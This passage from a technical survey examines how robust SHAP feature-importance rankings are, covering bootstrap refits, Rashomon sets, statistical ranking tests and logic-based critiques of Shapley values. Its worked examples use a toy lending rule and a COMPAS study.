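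The second check concerned inputs that carry no information. Tree models tend to give too much importance to inputs with many different values, because these offer more places to split and some splits separate the training cases by luck. Zhu and colleagues tried to correct for this by replacing each score with the smallest magnitude in its interval and averaging over cases. They simulated 2,000 cases with 50 inputs, five of them informative, and estimated the probability that an informative input ranks above an uninformative one. Averaged over five repetitions, this probability was 0.83 with their correction and 0.82 with ordinary SHAP scores, a gain too small to rely on. An existing method that computes the scores on cases left out of training reached 0.85.

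### Ranking by the distribution of scores over refits

*RoSHAP* uses bootstrap samples to produce the ranking itself. Its motivating example is a leukaemia dataset with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified the test patients perfectly, but their top three genes differed. Using one of these lists to choose genes for costly laboratory tests would therefore make the choice partly random.

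The method draws a bootstrap sample, refits the model, computes SHAP scores for the cases left out of the sample and adds up each input's absolute scores. Many repetitions give a distribution of totals for each input, which the metric reduces to one number:

$$(1-P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

$P_0$ is the share of refits in which the input's total is zero, $m$ is the median of its nonzero totals, and $s$ here is the standard deviation of its totals. Since $m^2/s$ is $m$ times $m/s$, an input gets a high value if its total is large both in absolute terms and relative to its variation.

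One simulation had 600 cases and 1,000 inputs, ten of them informative. With 1,000 refits, eight of the ten ranked in the top 12. With ten refits, eight still did, but the lowest-ranked informative input fell from 85th place to 317th. According to the results table, a single run of ordinary SHAP put five in the top 12 (four according to the text) and gave the strongest input a score of zero. That run is a doubtful baseline, because the same input never had a total of zero in 1,000 refits, and LIME, another attribution method, ranked it second.

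The results on real data are less striking. The researchers retrained the model on the top-ranked inputs from each of several methods. The inputs that *RoSHAP* selected gave strong accuracy on the leukaemia data, but all the methods performed about equally well on a dataset of 6,598 molecular shapes. Predictive performance is also a weak test of a ranking, since many sets of inputs may predict equally well.

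To justify using few refits, the paper shows that an input's total is approximately normally distributed under certain conditions, one of which is that the scores of different cases vary independently. This condition is questionable, because all the scores in one refit come from the same model, and an input that the model leaves out scores zero for every case. The paper reports that the approximation fails on the leukaemia data, where a few patients account for most of the variation.

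The metric can rank one input above another even if the second has the larger total in nearly every refit, so its ranking is not a worst-case guarantee. Suppose one input has a median total of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, another has a median of 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and neither total is ever zero. The metric gives the first input 100 and the second 80, so the first ranks higher. But if the totals are independent and normally distributed, the second input has the larger total in about 97.5% of refits. A dominance certificate, by contrast, fails if a single distribution in the box contradicts it.

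The refits also all resample the same dataset. If it has too few applicants with flag $y$, most of the bootstrap samples will too, and the ranking may be stable across refits but still wrong for the real population.

### Every model that fits well enough

Bootstrap refits cover only the models that one training procedure produces. Laberge and colleagues instead consider every model of a given type whose error on the data is at most some tolerance $\epsilon$. This collection is called the Rashomon set. They keep only the statements that hold for every model in it, which gives the same kind of guarantee as dominance.

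No one can list all these models, but for some types the extremes are easy to compute. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, fitted by least squares, the models within the tolerance form an ellipsoid around the best-fitting one, and the scores are linear in the model's weights. The difference between two inputs' scores then ranges over

$$d\pm c\,\sqrt{\epsilon-\epsilon_0},$$

where $d$ is the difference in the best-fitting model, $\epsilon_0$ is that model's mean squared error, and $c$ depends on the data, the case and the pair of inputs. If neither score changes sign and $d$ is positive, the ranking therefore holds as long as the extra error is at most $(d/c)^2$. A gap twice as large survives four times as much extra error.

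For random forests, Laberge and colleagues train 1,000 trees and consider every forest made of at least $m$ of them, choosing $m$ large enough that all these forests stay within the tolerance. An input's lowest score across these forests is the average of its $m$ smallest scores in the individual trees. Other forests may also be within the tolerance, so a ranking that holds for all the forests considered could fail for one left out.

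Choosing the tolerance requires judgement, because fewer statements hold for all the models as it increases. Laberge and colleagues look for a bend in the curve of the number of statements against the tolerance, because they don't want a slightly larger tolerance to overturn their statements. For house prices between about \$50,000 and \$500,000, they allowed an extra error of \$200. Even so, the models' predictions for the cheapest house, which sold for \$52,000, ranged from \$40,000 to \$83,000. Models with nearly the same overall error can thus make very different predictions for an individual case. For the house with the third-highest price, every model ranked overall quality first, but the order of the next three inputs depended on the model.

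They also studied COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They compared a 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences, who scored 6 out of 10 for risk, with a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, who scored 3. Since COMPAS is proprietary, they fitted their own regression models to its scores and used integrated gradients, an attribution method related to SHAP. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the first man's higher score, but in other models with a loss at most 2% above the minimum, its contribution was negative. Age contributed to the higher score and ranked first in all of these models.

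This shows that the data do not determine the role of race in this comparison, at least for the types of model Laberge and colleagues tried. It cannot show whether COMPAS itself uses race. The fitted models have seven inputs, whereas COMPAS uses 137, and Laberge and colleagues warn against treating their results as facts about it.

### Error in the estimated scores

Even with one model, one case and one known population, the computed ranking may be wrong if the scores are Monte Carlo estimates. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give tests for this. The simplest way to estimate an input's score is to draw random groups of the other inputs, measure what the input adds to each group and average the results. If the draws are separate for each input, the estimates are independent and, with enough draws, approximately normal.

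To verify the top input, the analyst tests it against each of the others and accepts it only if it passes every comparison. The threshold doesn't need to be stricter when there are more competitors, because if some other input really has a higher score, the test against that input alone will catch the error with the required probability. The tests do have to account for the analyst having picked the input because it came first. When the runner-up is the closest rival, this means halving the permitted error rate $\alpha$. The analyst then tests the second-place input against all lower ones, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, all the verified ranks are correct. A variant verifies the top $K$ inputs as a set without ordering them.

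In the bank example with $p_x=p_y=1/2$ and $p_z=0.55$, flag $z$ scores about 0.183 for the applicant 000 and flag $x$ about 0.171. If each draw uses one random group of inputs and one random applicant from the population, separating the two flags at $\alpha=0.05$ takes about 7,200 draws per flag by Goldwasser and Hooker's formula. Halving the gap would take about four times as many draws. If $p_z were really 0.45$, about 6,500 draws would be enough to show that $z$ ranks below $x$. The test therefore certifies whichever ranking holds for the assumed population, and more draws do not show whether that population is the right one.

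Goldwasser and Hooker tested their method on neural networks for five datasets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. The share of runs with a wrongly verified ranking or set did not exceed $\alpha$ for any case, even with KernelSHAP, whose estimates are not fully independent. However, the tests often verified very little. On a credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 inputs, they could not verify even the top input at $\alpha=0.05$ for more than a quarter of the cases.

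An analyst whose ranking fails the test can take more draws, but repeating the test on the growing sample until it passes would raise the error rate. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two ways to avoid this. One is to discard the draws for the two inputs the test could not separate and draw a new, larger sample for them. The other is to use a sequential test, which stays valid however often the analyst checks the data. The sequential test made fewer errors but needed more draws, and for most datasets it failed to verify a complete top-five ranking within the budget.

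The same reasoning applies to dominance when the analyst can only estimate the model's scores. Suppose the analyst chooses inputs $x$ and $y$ in advance, tests whether $x$ scores higher than $y$ at each corner of the box at level $\alpha$, and certifies that $x$ dominates $y$ only if every test passes. If dominance fails, $y$ scores higher than $x$ at some corner, and the test at that corner wrongly passes with probability at most $\alpha$. The certificate's error rate is therefore at most $\alpha$, even with 256 corners. But inputs that tie at a corner will almost never pass, however many draws the analyst takes.

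The table compares these methods with the dominance test over a box.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance test of Cifuentes and colleagues | input probabilities within a box | model, case | the order of two inputs for every distribution in the box |
| Interval-valued SHAP of Zhu and colleagues, worst-case version | leaf values, through $s$ unlabelled cases | tree structure, background distribution, case | bounds on a score, or on a margin, for every placement of the $s$ cases |
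| *RoSHAP* | training sample and refitted model | original dataset, training procedure | no guarantee for any single refit; it ranks inputs by typical size and stability |
| Ranking tests of Goldwasser and Hooker | random draws used to estimate the scores | model, case, background distribution | the verified ranks match the exact scores with probability at least $1-\alpha$ |
| Agreement across models, from Laberge and colleagues | all models of one type with error at most $\epsilon$ | dataset, type of model, case, background distribution | a sign or an order for every model considered |

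## What can a certified ranking or zero fail to say about the model?

All of these guarantees concern scores, so a lender can draw a wrong conclusion from a valid certificate if the score doesn't measure what the lender wants to know. For example, an input that makes no difference to the decision on an applicant may still have a nonzero score for that applicant in every realistic population.

### Inputs that guarantee a decision

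The lender from earlier accepts everyone except people who have missed a payment ($x=1$) and have no guarantor ($y=0$). Applicant 00 has no missed payment and no guarantor. Her payment record is enough to get her accepted, so a guarantor would change nothing. Yet her missing guarantor gets a score of $-\tfrac12p_xp_y$, which is below zero whenever some people have missed payments and some have guarantors.

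Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use logic to define when an input matters to a decision. A set of inputs is sufficient for an entity's decision if fixing them at the entity's values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other inputs take. An abductive explanation is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that it stops being sufficient if it loses any input. An input is formally relevant for an entity if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise.

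The table applies this to the lender's four types of applicant, with SHAP scores for a population in which half have missed a payment and, independently, half have a guarantor.

| Applicant ($x$, $y$) | Decision | Abductive explanations | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | accept | $\{x\}$ | 3/8 | −1/8 |
| 01 | accept | $\{x\}$ and $\{y\}$ | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 11 | accept | $\{y\}$ | −1/8 | 3/8 |
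| 10 | reject | $\{x,y\}$ | −3/8 | −3/8 |

The guarantor is irrelevant for 00, and the payment record is irrelevant for 11, but neither has a score of zero. The irrelevant input's score has the smaller magnitude in this example, though that is not always the case.

### An irrelevant input with the largest score

Exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant input a nonzero score, give a relevant input a score of zero, and rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that all of these can happen with as few as four binary inputs.

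In one of their examples, the model accepts when $x_1=0$ and exactly one of $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ is 1. The entity is 0000, which the model rejects. With $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0, the model rejects whatever $x_1$ is, and no other minimal set guarantees the rejection. Input $x_1$ is therefore irrelevant and the other three are relevant. If each input is 1 half the time, the score of $x_1$ comes from these contributions:

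| Other inputs already held at 0 | Expected output | With $x_1$ also held at 0 | Change | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| any one | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| any two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The irrelevant input scores 11/64, or about 0.172. Each relevant input scores about −0.120, so the irrelevant input's score is the largest in magnitude.

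Considering more distributions does not correct this. The closed form shows that, under any product distribution, the score of $x_1$ is never negative and the other three scores are never positive, so the irrelevant input always dominates every relevant one. Its score can also be certified as the largest in magnitude. If all four probabilities lie between 0.45 and 0.55, it has the largest magnitude at every corner of the box, although the smallest margin is only 0.001.

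Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the difference in sign between the scores doesn't matter to the comparison, because $x_1$ plays no part in keeping or changing the decision. They also found cases in which an irrelevant input outscores a relevant one of the same sign. They checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs at all 16 entities, under the uniform distribution. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant input had a score of larger magnitude than a relevant one for at least one entity. That figure overstates how common the problem is for a single explanation, because it can happen at any of 16 entities per function. Counted by entity, the share was about 10%. An irrelevant input had the score of largest magnitude for about 0.16% of entities.

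A relevant input can also score zero, which directly affects the irrelevancy test. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists as a separate problem the case where a relevant input scores zero while an irrelevant one does not. Under the earlier rule $x$ XOR ($y$ OR $z$), only all three values of the entity 000 together guarantee its rejection, so $x$ is relevant, but its score is zero in some populations.

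### Scores based on guarantees

The critics do not blame the Shapley value itself for these results. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, keep it and replace the value function. Their main example is a tree with two inputs and numerical outputs. It gives 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it gives 3/2 if the second is 1 and −1/2 if the second is 0. For the entity 11, the first input alone guarantees the output of 1, so the second is irrelevant. Under the uniform distribution the first scores 0 and the second scores 1/4. (This requires that only equal outputs count as the same. The paper states a tolerance of 0.5, under which 3/2 would pass for 1 and the second input would be relevant too.)

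Changing the population does not restore the order here either, because the irrelevant input dominates under every product distribution. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that the inputs are 0, the scores are $q_1(q_2-\tfrac12)$ and $q_1q_2$. The second score, which belongs to the irrelevant input, is always larger by $q_1/2$.

Létoffé and colleagues first consider replacing the value function with the probability that the output matches the entity's when some inputs are held fixed. This probability still depends on the distribution. They tested the change on six decision trees with more than two possible outputs, covering 112 cases. The ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version never did. However, the change doesn't fix the problem for a model that outputs only 0 or 1. If the entity's output is 1, the probability of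 the same output equals the expected output, so the scores stay the same, and if it is 0, the scores only change sign, so the four-input counterexample still holds.

The second replacement sets $v(S)$ to 1 if holding the inputs in $S$ fixed guarantees the entity's output, and to 0 otherwise. An input's score is then zero exactly when the input is irrelevant. For the applicant 00, the payment record scores 1 and the guarantor scores 0. In the four-input example, $x_1$ scores 0 and the other inputs score 1/3 each.

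This value function depends on which combinations of inputs can occur, but not on how often they do. Under a product distribution with every probability strictly between 0 and 1, all combinations can occur, so the scores are the same throughout the box. An analyst therefore needs no uncertainty region and can compare two inputs with a single calculation. However, Létoffé and colleagues prove that these scores are NP-hard to compute for deterministic and decomposable circuits, for which ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time. The scores are also never negative, so they do not indicate whether an input favours acceptance or rejection.

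In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) make the method practical by checking guarantees against a sample. A set of inputs held fixed counts as sufficient if every row in the sample that matches the entity on those inputs has the same output as the entity. Their program, nuSHAP, can check this quickly for any model, and it estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the inputs.

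Exact scores computed from a sample may still be wrong for the population, because the sample may lack some types of row. Duplicating a row has no effect on these scores, but adding a new type of row can change them greatly. Suppose the bank that allows at most one flag has a sample of 10,000 applicants, and all the rejected ones have flags $x$ and $y$ but not $z$. For the applicant 000, holding either $x$ or $y$ at 0 rules out all of these rejections, so the scores are 1/2 for $x$, 1/2 for $y$ and 0 for $z$. Adding one applicant with only flags $y$ and $z$ changes the scores to 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The marginal SHAP scores would each change by less than 0.0001.

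A gap in the sample can also make an irrelevant input look relevant. In the tree with two inputs, suppose the sample has no row 01. Among the remaining rows, holding either input at 1 guarantees the output, so both inputs score 1/2, although the second is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and his co-authors acknowledge that explanations from a sample may not match those of the model, but also describe nuSHAP as guaranteed not to mislead, which is true only relative to the sample. An analyst using this method would still have to consider a set of plausible samples, or at least which missing combinations could overturn the result.

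*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* compared nuSHAP's rankings with those of ordinary SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few inputs. With SHAP scores ranked by magnitude, the average overlap was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers, 0.31 on census data and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The paper takes the low overlap as evidence that SHAP's rankings are wrong. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one a user needs. The image result is especially hard to interpret. Each image has 784 pixels and the samples averaged about 2,900 images, so a few pixels may seem to guarantee a digit only because the sample lacks a counterexample.

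### Average influence and guaranteed influence

A defender of SHAP can accept all the counterexamples and reply that the score measures something different, namely how an input changes the average output as one learns the entity's values in a random order. In the four-input model, learning that $x_1=0$ doubles the chance of acceptance from 3/16 to 3/8, even though $x_1$ no longer matters once the other three values are known. The dispute is therefore about the value function, which the axioms do not specify, as Sarpong and Commey note.

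Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed". Their examples justify only the narrower claim that neither the size of a score nor a zero shows whether an input is needed to guarantee the decision. People read the scores that way, and Marques-Silva and Huang quote earlier researchers who promised that the scores reflect any effect an input has. But an input that is irrelevant to a decision can still matter to the person the decision concerns. The entity 0000 could gain acceptance by changing any one of $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$. If $x_1$ were 1, no change to those three would help.

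Scores that ignore probabilities can also mislead. Suppose a lender rejects anyone with flag $x$ and anyone with both flags $y$ and $z$. One applicant in five has flag $x$, and one in a thousand has each of the others. For an applicant with none of the flags, the abductive explanations are $\{x,y\}$ and $\{x,z\}$, so the guarantee-based scores are 2/3 for $x$ and 1/6 each for $y$ and $z$. The ordinary SHAP scores are about 0.2 for $x$ and 0.0000004 for each of the other two. Someone who has to prove that no applicant like this one could ever be rejected needs to know about $y$ and $z$. But the guarantee-based scores give each of them a quarter of the weight of $x$, which is far too much for someone who wants to know what usually separates accepted applicants from rejected ones.

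An analyst should therefore decide which question to ask before testing whether the answer is robust. A dominance certificate for ordinary SHAP scores does not show what guaranteed this decision, whichever box the analyst chooses.

### What scores reveal about nearby cases

Many users also want to know how the model's output for a particular applicant would change if one input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores like SHAP cannot answer this question in general.

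The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the same score as it would if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input varies continuously, though the proof extends to inputs with more than a few distinct values. The background distribution must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of the case. Finally, the analyst must know so little about the model that it could be any function made of a few straight pieces near and far from the case. Moderately large neural networks meet this condition.

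Under these conditions, for any model behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the class has both. A test that uses only the score therefore has no better guarantee than random guessing. Its worst-case rate of detecting a given behaviour cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms.

To illustrate the construction, suppose a model has one input, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The SHAP score is then the model's output for the case minus its average output. If the case is at 0.5, where the output is also 0.5, the output can average 0.5 between 0.4 and 0.6 whether it rises or falls there. The score then depends only on the average output outside that interval. It is +0.3 if that average is 0.125 and −0.3 if it is 0.875. Either score is possible whether the output rises or falls near the case, so the score can't be used to tell which it does.

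Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for one fixed background distribution, and in general a certificate over many distributions has the same limitation. Suppose the model rises or falls between 0.4 and 0.6 as before, and drops to 0 by 0.3 on one side and by 0.7 on the other. Now consider the large set of distributions that put at least half their weight outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The average output is at most 0.3 under all of them, so the score is at least 0.2. The certificate of a positive score is valid, but it is the same whether the model rises or falls near the case.

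The same misreading is possible with binary inputs, which the theorem does not cover. In the rule $x$ XOR ($y$ OR $z$), suppose $p_x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and $p_y$ and $p_z$ each lie between 0.8 and 0.9. For the rejected entity 000, the SHAP interval of $x$ runs from about 0.069 to 0.156. An analyst can therefore certify that $x=0$ pushes towards acceptance in every plausible population, even though changing $x$ to 1 would get this entity accepted.

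A wide enough box can support one conclusion about the entity, that changing $x$ alone cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance. In a population where everyone matches the entity on all inputs except $x$, the score is $p_x$ times the difference between the entity's output and its output with $x$ changed. The conclusion follows if the box contains such a population with $p_x$ above 0 and the score is never negative in the box. But the analyst could have learned this by running the model once with $x$ changed.

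Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend running the model. They calculate that, for a model with ten inputs whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% probability whether a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The method raises no false alarms. In experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, they retrained ten networks per dataset and examined 20 cases for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at finding the inputs to which the output was most sensitive. Simpler methods based on the model's slope near the case did better on some tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. These results matter because the theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might have been easier to interpret.

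*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if learning it narrows the possible models to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. SHAP scores are uninformative in this sense when the model could be any decision tree, but informative when the tree is known to be shallow. One remedy the paper proposes is to certify that an explanation holds for all cases in a region around the one explained. A dominance certificate does not provide this, because it covers a region of distributions rather than a region of cases.

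With binary inputs, a certificate discards almost all the information in the scores over a box. It keeps only the sign of a score or the order of two scores. The coefficients of an input's SHAP polynomial determine $D$, the difference that input makes to the output, for every combination of the other inputs. An analyst who knew every input's polynomial and the entity's output could reconstruct the whole model.

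### One applicant, the whole model and the world

An input is formally relevant for at least one entity exactly when the model uses it. If changing only that input changes some entity's output, then the other inputs can't guarantee that output, so every abductive explanation for that entity includes the input. Conversely, if an abductive explanation needs the input, then changing the input changes the output for some combination of the other inputs.

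If an input's score for one applicant is zero throughout a box with intervals of positive width, the input is irrelevant for everyone. A nonzero score throughout the box shows only that the input is relevant for someone, not necessarily this applicant. For example, the missing guarantor has a nonzero score for applicant 00 because guarantors matter to people who have missed payments.

Rankings do not carry over from one applicant to another. In every population, the payment record scores at least as high as the guarantor for applicant 00, and the guarantor scores at least as high as the payment record for applicant 11. A lender could truthfully publish either certificate, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a description of the lending rule.

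The vertex theorem does not apply to the average absolute scores that analysts use to rank inputs for the whole model, because the probabilities also determine how much each entity counts in the average. For example, if a model outputs the value of its only input, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the score is $-p$ for the entity 0 and $1-p$ for the entity 1, and the average magnitude is $2p(1-p)$. If $p$ can range from 0.2 to 0.8, this average is 0.32 at both ends of the range but 0.5 at $p = 0.5$. Analysts can still certify a global ranking by checking that the magnitude of one input's score is at least that of the other's for every possible entity, but few pairs of inputs will pass.

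Even a ranking that holds for every applicant describes only the model. Günther and colleagues, among others, call the marginal value function interventional because it changes some inputs while leaving the others alone. The intervention is on the numbers that enter the model. A person who finds a guarantor may also change other things, such as how much she borrows, and the score does not take this into account.

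The score also doesn't show whether an input causes the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose half of a lender's customers have steady jobs. Among customers with steady jobs, 80% have a guarantor and 90% repay. Among the rest, 20% have a guarantor and 50% repay. Guarantors have no effect on repayment within either group. But 82% of customers with a guarantor repay, compared with 58% of those without one, so a model that has no data on jobs will predict higher repayment for customers with a guarantor. The lender may be able to certify that having a guarantor raises the prediction in every plausible population. If it then helped every customer find a guarantor, the repayment rate would stay at 70%. The same model would get the same certificate if guarantors did make people repay, and a wider box would not reveal the difference, because the tests use the model and the distribution of its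 inputs but no data on who repaid.
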